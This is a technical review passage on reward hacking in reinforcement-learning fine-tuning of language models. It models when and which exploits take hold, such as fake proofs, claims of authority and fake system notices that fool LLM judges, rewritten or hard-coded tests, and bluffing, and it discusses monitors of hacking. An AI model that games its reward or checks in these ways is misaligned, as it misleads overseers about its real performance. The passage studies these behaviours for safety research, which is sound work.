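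- Every class whose share rises above a stated floor at any point.
- "None by step T" if no class passes the threshold, where T is the last step of the run.

The first and final exploits in a run can differ, as in the run described earlier where "{" overtook another pattern. In four other runs against LLM judges, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns. The pattern that the judge accepted less often was more common in the initial policy's answers. It took hold first in all four runs, but the other pattern had replaced it by step 300 in three of them.

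The floor needs a stated denominator. In *Countdown-Code*, the 3B policy changed the input numbers in 6.8% of its hacks at temperature 0, or about 4.1% of all its answers. A 5% floor would therefore include this class if measured against hacks but exclude it if measured against all answers. Grouping also affects the thresholds. If three kinds of padding each make up 3% of answers, none passes a 5% threshold, but padding as a whole does. The same run is then "none by step T" if the kinds are counted separately and has an onset if they are counted together.

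Lyu and colleagues evaluated their policies every ten steps on 200 sampled answers. They counted an answer towards a class if it fitted the pattern, was wrong and the judge accepted it. They recorded onset when the class's share was at least 5 percentage points above its level at step 0 in two consecutive evaluations. A preference reward model only gives scores, so a study that uses one must define "accepted", for example as a score above the initial policy's average for that prompt.

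Both parts of the onset rule guard against false onsets. Suppose the initial policy produces some exploit in 4% of its answers and training doesn't change that rate. If the threshold is 5% of answers, an evaluation of 200 answers will reach it by chance 28% of the time, and a run with 30 evaluations will almost certainly show a false onset. Measuring the rise from step 0 removes most of these errors, but the step-0 measurement is noisy too. In about one run in ten, the first 200 answers will contain four or fewer cases instead of the expected eight. If there are four, a later evaluation needs only 14 cases to show a 5-point rise. Each evaluation has about a 3% chance of this, so about 61% of such runs will show at least one false onset over 30 evaluations. Requiring the rise in two consecutive evaluations cuts that 61% to about 3%. A larger sample at step 0 would also help, and it adds little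 work because the study takes it only once.

The choice of rule changed the number of onsets counted in Lyu and colleagues' data. Across their 24 main runs with four of the judges, the rule gave nine. Halving the threshold and accepting a single evaluation raised the count to 12, while doubling the threshold left it at nine.

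## Why runs with the same settings can find different exploits

Reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only after the policy has produced it and the reward has accepted it. Chance enters at both points. The policy samples its answers, and an LLM judge that accepts a nonsense answer to one problem may reject the same answer to the next. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions into one number, the *exposure* of an exploit:

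exposure = N × p × a

N is the number of answers the policy generates in each training step. The exploit's *propensity*, p, is the share of the initial policy's answers that contain it, and its acceptance rate, a, is the share of those answers that the reward accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of accepted answers containing the exploit in each step at the start of training. With 256 answers per step, an exploit that appears in 1% of answers and is accepted 78% of the time has an exposure of 2.0. One that appears in 2% and is accepted 31% of the time has an exposure of 1.6.

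### A race between two exploits

Call these exploits A and B, and suppose that whichever collects enough rewarded copies first takes over the run. If one copy is enough, B takes over in 1.6 / (2.0 + 1.6) = 44% of runs.

Now suppose that it takes 400 copies, which arrive independently and at a constant rate. A needs 400 / 2.0 = 200 steps on average and B needs 250. The standard deviation of each time is √400 divided by the exposure, which gives 10 steps for A and 12.5 for B. The difference between the two times has a standard deviation of about 16 steps. A's average lead of 50 steps is about three times that, so B comes first in only about 0.1% of runs.

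| Rewarded copies needed | Average steps for A | Average steps for B | Runs in which B comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 44% |
| 25 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 22% |
| 100 | 50 | 62.5 | 6% |
| 400 | 200 | 250 | 0.1% |

In the main experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the exploits that took hold had between 234 and 804 rewarded copies before their onset. If those copies had been independent and had arrived at a constant rate, exposure would nearly always determine which exploit took hold first, unless the exploits were very close. Repeated runs would then almost always begin with the same exploit.

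### How early luck grows

Each rewarded copy makes the next one more likely, so the copies are not independent. The first exploits in those runs received rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting exposure. A lucky cluster of copies in the first few steps raises an exploit's rate for the rest of the run, so early rewards matter more than later ones. The true chance that B comes first must therefore be between 0.1% and 44%.

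Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give a formula for this effect. Take two answers to the same prompt that earn the same reward, and suppose that training on other prompts does not affect them. If the policy gives them probabilities π₁ and π₂, then

rate of change of log(π₁ / π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V) / M

where M is the number of prompts and V is the share of the policy's answers to this prompt that the reward accepts. Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 1.1% and 0.9%. If both become ten times as common, the gap between them also grows tenfold, and their ratio then widens ten times as fast for the same V. The formula describes the average update, without sampling noise. Chance can supply the small initial gap, and training then enlarges it.

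The same feedback makes a lost exploit hard to recover. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) study correct solutions that a program can verify in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. As one kind of solution becomes rare, the policy seldom samples it, and its expected effect on the update approaches zero. They measured this loss of diversity in 14 of 15 comparisons on a 3-billion-parameter model, and it is one reason that a run tends to stay on a single exploit. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves a related result for a simple problem with a fixed set of actions. A policy that learns only from its own samples can, with positive probability, keep choosing inferior actions forever.

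The timing of onsets gives a rough idea of how much luck and other differences matter. Lyu and colleagues fitted a curve to the 12 first onsets in their main runs:

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

The curve gives an onset of about step 138 for A and 173 for B. Actual onsets typically differed from the curve by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so an exploit like A could easily take hold anywhere from step 94 to step 202. That is far more than the 5% scatter in the calculation with 400 independent copies. If the onsets of A and B each varied independently by a factor of about 1.5, B would come first in about a third of runs. A third is probably too high for repeated runs of one recipe, since the scatter also includes differences between judges and between starting policies.

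Chance matters most when an exploit is rare. Before any fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 answers from the policy in this experiment fitted any of the 14 exploit patterns under study. Even if the judge had accepted all of them, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 per step, or about eight rewarded answers in a 300-step run. An exploit with an exposure of 0.005 per step would be rewarded 1.5 times on average over 300 steps if its rate stayed constant, but it would never be rewarded in 22% of runs and would be rewarded three or more times in 19%. Sampling more answers per step raises the exposure in proportion. Deng and colleagues, whose simulator of onset alternates between sampling behaviours and reinforcing them, found that more answers per prompt can make onset earlier.

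Chance also matters when two exploits are nearly tied. With exposures of 2.0 and 1.9, the weaker exploit comes first in about 23% of runs, even if an exploit needs 400 independent copies to come first. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show in *Honesty Is a Race* how narrow the range of near-ties can be. They used GRPO, with rewards from a proof checker, to train a 3-billion-parameter model to say whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. Answering "derivable" always earned at least a small reward, even when the answer was false. Answering "underivable" earned a larger reward, but only if the checker accepted the supporting list of everything that does follow.

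The outcome depended on the ratio of the honest answer's expected reward to the bluff's. At 0.80, honesty collapsed in all three runs (two seeds, one run twice). At 0.95, all four seeds recovered after an early fall. At 0.93, one of two seeds recovered. Through step 30, those two runs were similar in honesty and in the quality of their supporting lists, and the one that later recovered had first fallen further. A model of this competition, fitted only to runs at other ratios, estimated a 15% to 59% chance of recovery at 0.93. The competition was between an exploit and honest answers, not between two exploits, but all the seeds started from the same policy, so the different outcomes at 0.93 came from the reinforcement learning.

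Seeds can diverge even without luck in sampling. Li and colleagues trained a very small model on single-digit multiplication with a checker that accepted one particular wrong answer to every problem. They computed each update exactly from the full distribution of answers, so the updates had no sampling noise. The average share of accepted answers that were wrong was about 13% before reinforcement learning and ended between 2% and 56% across ten seeds, with a median of 11%. The seeds probably differed in their starting models, which the researchers trained from scratch.

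Their other results show that exposure is not the only factor. When the checker accepted a given wrong answer to only one of the 64 problems, that share fell to 2.5% on average. The policy used the same weights for every prompt, so rejections of that answer on the other 63 problems also made it less likely on the one where it was accepted. Giving each problem its own weights removed the effect.

### Predicting the first exploit before training

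Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured in advance, identifies the exploit that takes hold first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, without a KL penalty, for 300 steps on mathematics problems with integer answers. At each step, the model generated eight answers to each of 32 problems. Every reward came from an LLM judge's yes-or-no verdict.

The policy almost never wrote the 14 patterns on its own, so the researchers planted them. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples, mostly its own correct answers, with some replaced by fixed strings such as "{" or "Thought process:". Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The doses rotated with the seed, so each pattern received each dose once over three seeds. To measure propensity, the researchers sampled 4,000 answers from each fine-tuned policy, separately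 for hard and easy problems. To measure acceptance, they gave each judge every string as the answer to 471 problems. They recorded the exposures before reinforcement learning began.

| Runs | Judges | Problems | Planted patterns | Runs with an onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Four core judges | Hard | 14 | 7 |
| 12 | The same four | Easy | 14 | 0 |
| 9 | Three other judges, held out as a test | Hard | 14 | 5 |
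| 3 | The most vulnerable core judge | Hard | None | 0 |

Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems, and in none of the other 15. In all 12, the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure, which is acceptance rate multiplied by propensity. It also had the highest acceptance rate in six of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in two, but in five it had neither.

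These 12 successes are less independent than they look, because the runs started from only three fine-tuned checkpoints. Because of the rotation, a new seed also changed the planted doses and the fine-tuned policy, as well as the sampling during training. The three runs described earlier, which each began with a different exploit, are therefore evidence that the starting policy matters, but they show little about the effect of the reinforcement learning seed by itself.

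The same caution applies to the judge that the policy exploited in only one of three runs. That was the only one of the three in which the highest exposure passed 1.92. No pattern below that threshold took hold in any of the 36 runs. The researchers set the threshold from the core judges, and it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with held-out judges. In the ninth, a pattern reached 2.74 but did not take hold.

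On easy problems, exposures as high as 9.4 produced no onset. The likely reason is the way GRPO scales rewards within a group. If the judge accepts one of eight answers to a problem, that answer scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average. If the judge accepts six, each scores only 0.54 above it. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of answers on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones, so each rewarded exploit moved the policy much less on the easy problems. An exploit's average advantage in a group is roughly

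(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. An exploit that passes less often than the average answer therefore loses ground, however many rewards it collects. Multiplying this advantage by propensity gave a slightly better predictor than exposure of which patterns would take hold.

### Two patterns at a time, and one pattern blocked

Fourteen is a lot of planted patterns, and the planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In four of the runs, the pattern with the higher exposure had the lower acceptance rate, and in the other two it had the lower propensity. The table gives each pattern's exposure, with its acceptance rate in brackets.

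| Setting and seed | Pattern with higher exposure | Other pattern | First onset | Later onset of the other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, seed 0 | Claim of authority: 3.33 (61%) | Fake proof: 1.35 (90%) | Step 60 | None |
| F1, seed 1 | Claim of authority: 3.37 (61%) | Fake proof: 0.89 (90%) | Step 50 | Step 70 |
| F2, seed 0 | "{": 4.33 (69%) | "Thought process:": 1.46 (86%) | Step 40 | Step 50 |
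| F2, seed 1 | "{": 4.55 (69%) | "Thought process:": 1.24 (86%) | Step 40 | Step 170 |
| P2, seed 0 | Fake proof: 3.23 (90%) | Fake system notice: 1.43 (30%) | Step 60 | None |
| P2, seed 1 | Fake proof: 3.66 (90%) | Fake system notice: 1.55 (30%) | Step 50 | None |

The pattern with the higher exposure took hold first in all six runs, within the range of steps that the researchers had recorded in advance, though at only 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step. However, the two exposures were never close. The researchers trained a policy only if the leading exposure was at least 1.3 times the next one, and the actual ratios ran from 2.3 to 3.8. They also dropped an earlier pair of patterns because exposure and propensity did not reliably favour different patterns when they resampled the measurements.

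To imitate a repair, the researchers repeated four of the main runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of these runs, while acceptance rate alone predicted it in none. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the first exploit did not change. In the other two, they blocked the exploit that had originally come first, and a different one took hold only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. For an auditor, this suggests that repairing a single flaw may gain very little time.

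In one of the four runs, the exploit predicted from exposure did not take hold. This exploit, a fake system notice, passed 30% of the time, but the judge was already accepting 26% of all answers, so it gained almost no advantage. The pattern that did take hold had an exposure of 2.04, slightly below another at 2.15. With exposures that close, the other pattern might have taken hold under a different seed.

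### Why the first exploit may not last

In both F1 runs, the first exploit to take hold was the claim of authority, a sentence crediting the answer to "advanced algorithms". It lasted through the run with seed 0, but with seed 1 the fake proof took hold 20 steps later and had replaced it by step 300. This is the study's clearest difference between seeds, because the planted shares were the same in both runs.

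The fake proof started with a higher exposure in the run where it disappeared (1.35) than in the run where it took over (0.89). Those figures correspond to only about 23 and 15 cases in 4,000 sampled answers, so the true propensities may not have differed. The comparison still does not isolate chance in reinforcement learning, because each run started from its own fine-tuned policy, and the seed also determined which examples went into the fine-tuning and in what order.

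A takeover is possible because the group average changes. The judge in F1 accepted about 22% of answers at the start. By the formula above, claims of authority then had an average advantage of about 0.94, and fake proofs about 1.64. Each fake proof received more reinforcement, but fake proofs were four to six times rarer, so claims of authority received two to three times as much in total. Once claims of authority filled most groups, the judge accepted close to 61% of answers. At 60% acceptance, the advantage of a claim of authority is about 0.02, while that of a fake proof is still about 0.61. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly describes GRPO with noiseless rewards as pure selection that moves probability from kinds of answers with below-average reward to kinds with above-average reward.

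This advantage matters only if the policy still produces the fake proof. At a propensity of 0.39%, the fake proof appears about once in a step of 256 answers. If the rise of the claim of authority cut that rate tenfold, the fake proof would appear once in ten steps on average, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all in the next ten. Whether it survived would then depend on a few samples. This probably explains the difference between the two F1 runs, since Lyu and colleagues report that the fake proof had disappeared from the policy's answers in the run that stayed on the first exploit. Chance may also have affected the timing in F2, where the second pattern took hold 10 steps after the first in one run and 130 steps after in the other.

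Six runs in the whole study had a second onset, and in all six the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one. Takeovers therefore predictably favor the pattern that the judge accepts more often, but exposure at the start doesn't predict whether one will happen. In P2, the judge accepted the first exploit more often than the other, and neither run had a takeover.

Where the likely exploits are already known, an auditor can predict the first one by measuring exposure, which takes little compute and no reinforcement learning. Repeated runs matter more for finding later exploits. The F1 run that stayed on the claim of authority did not reveal the larger flaw, which was that the judge accepted a fake proof 90% of the time. An auditor who saw only that run could easily have fixed the smaller flaw and stopped. Runs also look less consistent when compared by their final exploits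 than by their first ones. The first exploit matched in both the F1 and F2 pairs of seeds, but the final exploit matched only in the F2 pair.

The finding that first exploits are predictable and final ones are not rests on very few runs, and the design made the first exploit easier to predict. Planting gave the leading patterns hundreds of rewarded copies and wide margins, so luck tended to average out. An exploit that emerges naturally may start from a few copies in an entire run, in which case the first exploit could be as unpredictable as the later ones.

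The policy was also small, and each run lasted only 300 steps. All the patterns were known beforehand, so the study can't show whether exposure would predict an exploit that nobody had thought to measure. A pattern missing from all 4,000 samples could still have an exposure of up to 0.19 per step, which would be too low for a quick onset in these runs but might be enough for onset in a longer run. Exposure also depends on exact wording, since a planted string's acceptance rate could differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for its pattern.

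A preference reward model gives graded scores, which may make some exploits much less dependent on luck. A slightly longer answer can earn a slightly higher score, and every batch contains some answers that are longer than others, so the policy can learn to write longer answers without first producing a rare sample. That may be why summaries grew longer with every reward model Eisenstein and colleagues used, while the tendency to answer in lists varied with the reward model.

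## What repeated runs show about which exploit appears and when

Runs of the same recipe can differ in whether exploitation starts before training ends, when it starts, and which exploit takes over. Researchers have measured when exploitation starts in the most detail and which exploit takes over in the least. These studies used code tests, LLM judges and checks against reference answers as rewards, not preference reward models.

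### When exploitation starts

Deng and colleagues have the largest collection of repeated runs, 325 across 33 recipes. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 policies with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and code that passed the tests earned another 3.

In 305 of the runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but did not show the function. A policy could write its own run_tests(), and any code that passed it earned the full reward. An answer counted as a hack if its test function was rigged (for example, if it would pass an empty solution), even when the attempt earned nothing or the solution was also correct. In the other 20 runs, the prompt showed a few example tests, and code that passed only those earned the full reward.

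For eight of the recipes, the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter policy ten times. Each recipe fixed the order of the prompts, so its ten runs differed mainly in the answers the policy sampled. To test how well a few runs represent a recipe, the researchers randomly split its ten runs in half 100 times, each time using the median onset of one half to predict the median of the other. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the median being predicted, alongside the error of a simulator fitted without any of these runs. Except where a row lists other settings, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 16 prompts per step, with a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵.

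| Recipe | Error of five real runs | Error of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompt order, no. 1 | 16.9% | 13.3% |
| Random prompt order, no. 2 | 27.9% | 13.8% |
| Prompts that the initial policy hacked most come first | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| Prompts that the initial policy hacked most come last | 44.5% | 18.1% |
| Prompts that the initial policy solved most come first | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| 32 answers per prompt | 40.3% | 19.3% |
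| 64 answers per prompt | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| Learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 23.5% | 11.3% |

The 0% error for the last recipe almost certainly means that none of its ten runs reached the threshold. The researchers set the onset of such a run to the last step, so ten runs without an onset look like ten runs in perfect agreement. They do not state whether this recipe reached onset, but it also had zero error when they compared the 20th percentiles of the two halves. If even one run had reached onset early, it would have lowered the 20th percentile of its half. The alternative is that all ten runs crossed the threshold at the same step, which is hard to believe when no other recipe has an error below 8.8%.

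All ten runs are probably censored. Runs of this policy with the run_tests() loophole lasted 193 steps on average, and a lower learning rate slows every change in the policy, so exploitation may have needed more time. Without this recipe, the average error rises to 26.9% for five real runs and to 12.9% for the simulator.

The step at which exploitation starts varies more between individual runs than between medians of five runs. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, an average error of 26.9% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 40% of the typical onset. With a typical onset at step 100, about a third of runs would start exploiting before step 60 or after step 140. The standard deviation ranges from about 15% for the recipe that starts with easy prompts to about 60% for the recipe that leaves the most-hacked prompts until last.

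This spread also makes it hard to rank recipes. The rank correlation of the eight median onsets between the two halves averaged 0.67. The recipe with the low learning rate probably came last every time, which is easy to predict. If so, the correlation for the other seven was only about 0.50.

### Prompt order against sampling luck

The two random prompt orders resemble two rows of the crossed design described earlier, with ten runs in each row. The errors of 16.9% and 27.9% reflect the spread within each order. The difference between them may be chance, since two sets of ten runs with the same true spread would differ by this much about one time in seven. The paper's tables list errors but not onset steps, so they do not show how far apart the two median onsets were. Even with those medians, two orders would give only a very rough estimate of how much prompt order matters, because the upper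 end of a 95% interval for the standard deviation between orders would be about 70 times the lower end.

The evidence that a deliberately chosen order matters is stronger. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to select four prompt orders designed to delay hacking, then trained policies with them. In actual training, hacking began on average 96.6% later than under four ordinary orders, one random and three sorted by how often the initial policy hacked or solved each prompt. Sampling chance is unlikely to explain a near-doubling of onset time averaged over four orders in each group.

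The simulator suggests how both order and luck could affect the timing. For each training prompt, it keeps three probabilities: that the policy answers correctly, that it hacks, and that it does neither. The researchers estimate the starting values by sampling 1,024 answers to each prompt from the initial policy. Each simulated step then has three parts:

1. Take the prompts that the recipe schedules for this step, and draw answers at random according to their probabilities.
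2. Rate each answer against the others for its prompt, as GRPO does.
3. Combine these ratings into a signal for the whole batch, and use it to shift the probabilities for every prompt, including prompts outside the batch.

The shift applies to log-odds, the logarithm of how likely a correct answer or a hack is relative to "neither". If Δ is the change in a prompt's log-odds since the start of training, then, leaving out some smoothing over steps,

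new Δ = Δ + η(AΔ + b)

where η follows the learning rate, and A and b depend on the batch. A strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made. b lets a rewarded hack on one prompt make hacking more likely on another where the policy has not yet hacked. The fitted values of b differ between prompts, so some prompts spread hacking much more than others. A run could therefore start exploiting early because such a prompt comes early in the order, or because the policy happens to hack when it meets one.

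The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter policy under one recipe, then simulated each recipe for the larger policy 100 times. The simulated runs differ in onset even though the only randomness is in which answers are drawn, which supports the idea that random sampling produces much of the real spread. But the evidence is weaker for the spread than for the median. The simulator predicted the 20th percentile of onsets better than five real runs did for four recipes, but worse for three.

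The simulator can beat real runs of the recipe it is predicting because its median comes from 100 simulated runs and contains very little luck, while the comparison between two halves of the real runs contains luck on both sides. Even a forecast equal to the recipe's true median would miss the median of five real runs by about 17% on average, which is 23.5% divided by √2. A forecast that happened to match the median of all ten runs would miss by roughly half of 23.5%, or about 12%. The simulator's error of 11.3% is already near the lowest this test can register, and some of its accuracy is probably luck.

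### How the measurement moves the onset

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied the onset of reward hacking in a 4-billion-parameter policy. One LLM judge scored the policy's answers against a written rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if an answer had one planted feature, such as self-praise. The researchers dated the onset using two signals: the gap between the rewards with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers that had the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds for these signals and took the most frequent result as the onset.

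| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 threshold pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
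| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer from the first 60 steps has the feature, divided by the odds that a bad answer from those steps has it. Within each task, features with higher odds ratios took hold earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task reinforces a feature that good answers already tend to have.

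The study reports no repeated training runs, so the table compares planted features, not seeds. Differences between seeds probably can't explain the sevenfold gap between onsets at steps 68 and 478, but they could explain the gap between 68 and 91 if onsets here vary even roughly as much as they do in the code-test runs. The same caution applies to a test of bonus size. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the onset for particular words on medical questions came at steps 133, 91 and 70, and the onset for the format exploit came at steps 316, 301 and 262. Both came earlier with a larger bonus, so the direction is credible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

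The range column shows variation that comes from the choice of threshold, not from training. For the format exploit, changing the threshold moves the onset of a single run by 142 steps, because the exploit grew gradually and had no clear starting step.

An LLM that reads the training logs can be even less consistent. Wang and colleagues had several automatic detectors date the onset repeatedly for the same four runs. A simple monitor that looked at 16 checkpoints gave dates with a standard deviation of about 164 steps, compared with about 8 for an agent that could choose which checkpoints to inspect and run its own analysis. A researcher who used the simple monitor could find a large spread between runs even if the runs were identical.

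### Whether exploitation starts at all

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran every experiment ten times and used the share of runs that hacked as their main outcome. Each seed set the order of the training data and the software's other random number generators, so their runs differ in both prompt order and sampling. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy in three environments. In the first, the policy could overwrite the test function for coding problems. In the second, it could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third, it wrote biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts.

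Hacking in the coding environment started earlier in some runs than in others. The researchers therefore trained for 400 steps, which they judged long enough for hacking to develop fully if it was going to. This makes it less likely that a run that is slow to start hacking will be mistaken for one that never would, as may have happened with all ten runs at the low learning rate in the study by Deng and colleagues.

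Runs of the same recipe can differ in whether they produce hacking at all. When Wong and colleagues penalised coding answers that a simple monitor flagged, most runs still hacked, but some did not. The penalty reduced the incentive to hack without removing it, which may have made hacking and not hacking almost equally rewarding, as bluffing and honesty were in Bottman and Oblomkov's runs.

The number of runs counted as hacking also depends on the rule used. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking when exploiting answers outnumber correct ones. A run with 20% correct answers and 30% hacks meets this rule, but it has not reached onset under the rule that half of all answers must be hacks. They also count a run if its share of correct answers falls below half that of the initial policy, because some policies degenerated while trying to satisfy the monitor. Their total therefore combines these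 runs with runs that overwrote the tests.

Failed attempts also affect which exploit appears and when. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two policies of 3 and 4 billion parameters rewrite the tests for LeetCode problems. From the first step, the policies tried to do so in a large share of their answers. Most attempts failed because the policies' own code could not pass the new tests they wrote. Between about steps 10 and 25, the policies mostly went back to trying to solve the problems, but then they began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could never fail.

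If failed attempts count as hacks and make up half of the answers, the onset in such a run is step 1, before hacking has earned much reward. It comes after step 25 if only successful hacks count. Studies that report onsets should therefore give both the share of answers that attempt an exploit and the share that succeed.

Wu and Tang found the same three phases in five seeds for each policy, and with medium and hard problems both policies ended up hacking regardless of the seed. The 4-billion-parameter policy kept solving easier problems and did not return to hacking on them, while the 3-billion-parameter policy solved fewer and still returned to hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and both policies returned to hacking sooner when the limit was 10 instead of 50. These results fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that planted exploits took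 hold on hard problems but not on easy ones, and they suggest that the amount of reward a policy can earn by solving problems often matters more than the seed.

Sometimes hacking hardly develops at all. The research group EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 coding problems it had built with 26 kinds of loophole. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, across many variations of the training set-up, the policies learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In the one run that the post plots, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of the rise in measured hacking came from honest but buggy code that weak tests let through.

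These runs varied the settings as well as the seed, so they do not show how often any one recipe leads to hacking. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models do not easily carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another. But the same model family learned to overwrite run_tests() in experiments by Deng and colleagues and by Wong and colleagues, probably because that one trick worked on every problem. With 26 loopholes spread over different problems, the model encounters each exploit much less often, and a rewarded exploit on one problem gives little help on the next.

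### Which exploit a run reaches

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the exploit in advance. Wang and colleagues planted one feature per run. Deng and colleagues offered one loophole per environment, and their simulator puts every hack in a single category. Ten runs that all overwrite the tests are evidence about when the policy finds that loophole, but not about whether it would have exploited a different one if several had been available.

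Runs can still differ in how they exploit the same loophole. A policy that writes its own test function can leave it empty, print results instead of checking them, or test only easy cases. Wu and Tang report that their policies moved from failed checks to print statements consistently across seeds. This suggests that runs can agree even when exploit classes are defined narrowly. But test rewriting was common from the first step, so every run had plenty of samples to learn the version that worked. Runs may agree less on rarer exploits.

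In the environment with visible example tests, a policy could earn the full reward by writing a genuine but faulty solution that happened to pass the examples, or by hard-coding the expected outputs. Deng and colleagues report that among the answers that passed only the examples, faulty solutions were relatively common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate training.

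Both kinds of answer earned the same reward, so exposure at the start would have favoured the faulty solutions. A plausible reason hard-coding dominated instead is that it works on any problem that shows its examples, while a faulty algorithm passes on one problem and fails on the next. Rewards for hard-coding would then reinforce the same habit on every such problem. The environment had ten runs for each of the two policy sizes, but the dominant exploit is reported only for the environment as a whole, not for each seed.

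An experiment in which many exploits compete would be more informative, and EleutherAI's 26 loopholes could have provided one if the policies had hacked more. In later work, EleutherAI replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on example exploits, partly because the learning curve of fine-tuning was much more predictable. This suited its aim of testing an early-warning method, but it removed the variation that repeated reinforcement learning runs would have measured.

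The fine-tuned model, GPT-OSS-20b, shows how little early evidence there can be about which exploits appear. At the first checkpoint, about 10,000 attempts contained two exploits, with one example of each. In one, the code took the right answer from an argument that the checker had passed to it, and in the other it included a string that made the checker skip the tests. A second sample from the same model could easily have contained two different exploits. Four other kinds, generally more complicated, did not appear until checkpoint 25 or later. Their late arrival is probably a real pattern, because they were absent over several checkpoints.

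Deng and colleagues recorded the text of every answer at every step and plan to release the dataset. If someone sorted the rigged test functions into narrow classes, the dataset might be enough to tell whether the ten runs of a recipe settle on the same class. Runs that reached onset at very different steps would be the most useful to compare, because they would show whether early and late starts lead to the same exploit.

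## How far the KL of the best gold score moves between runs

Anyone who uses the KL at which the gold score peaks to decide when to stop training needs to know how much it varies between runs. Estimates can differ because the gold curves themselves differ or because evaluation noise makes a different checkpoint look best in each run. Noise matters a great deal because the curve is very flat near its peak.

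### The formula and its peak

Let d be the square root of the KL. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to the gold score in reinforcement learning is

gold score = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how much quality the policy gains early on, and β sets how quickly overoptimisation erodes that gain. The curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the formula to hold at very small KL. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which avoids the problem, but that version extrapolated much worse.

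The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve, α − β log d − β, is zero. This happens at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

The peak-gold KL is the square of d*, and substituting d* into the formula gives a peak height of βd*.

Suppose that α/β = 3. Then d* is about 7.4, and the gold score peaks at about 55 nats. In a second run with the same β and a 5% larger α, it would peak at about 74 nats, a 35% larger KL, and the peak score would be 16% higher. The peak-gold KL is this sensitive because it depends exponentially on α/β. In this example, a 1% change in either parameter moves it by about 6%.

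A smooth trend can therefore hide considerable variation in the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues found that α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, and that β changed smoothly with size when they held α constant. Differences between runs would appear as scatter around that trend. Scatter of 3% in β would be hard to see on a plot, but with α/β = 3 it would move the KL of the peak by 16% to 20%.

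Other work disagrees about whether the gold score peaks. *RePO* (2025), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model, found that the same formula fitted well with GPT-4 win rates as the gold score and a reward margin as the distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes that performance grows roughly with the square root of the KL until the KL reaches the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, then stops growing. That curve fitted its experiments with an R² of 97% to 99%, but they used best-of-n sampling and reweighting of the initial policy's answers, not reinforcement learning. If a gold curve levels off without falling, which late checkpoint scores highest depends only on noise, so a peak-gold KL means very little.

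### How flat the top is

The formula also gives the gold score a run loses by stopping at the wrong distance. At x times d*, the gold score is x(1 − log x) times its peak height, whatever the values of α and β. The table uses the example with a peak at 55 nats.

| Distance as a multiple of d* | KL (nats) | Gold score as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 | 95.0% |
| 0.8 | 35 | 97.9% |
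| 0.9 | 44 | 99.5% |
| 1.0 | 55 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 66 | 99.5% |
| 1.2 | 79 | 98.1% |
| 1.3 | 92 | 95.9% |
| 2.0 | 218 | 61.4% |

A measurement error of 2% of the peak height can make a checkpoint with a KL between about 36 and 79 nats look like the best one.

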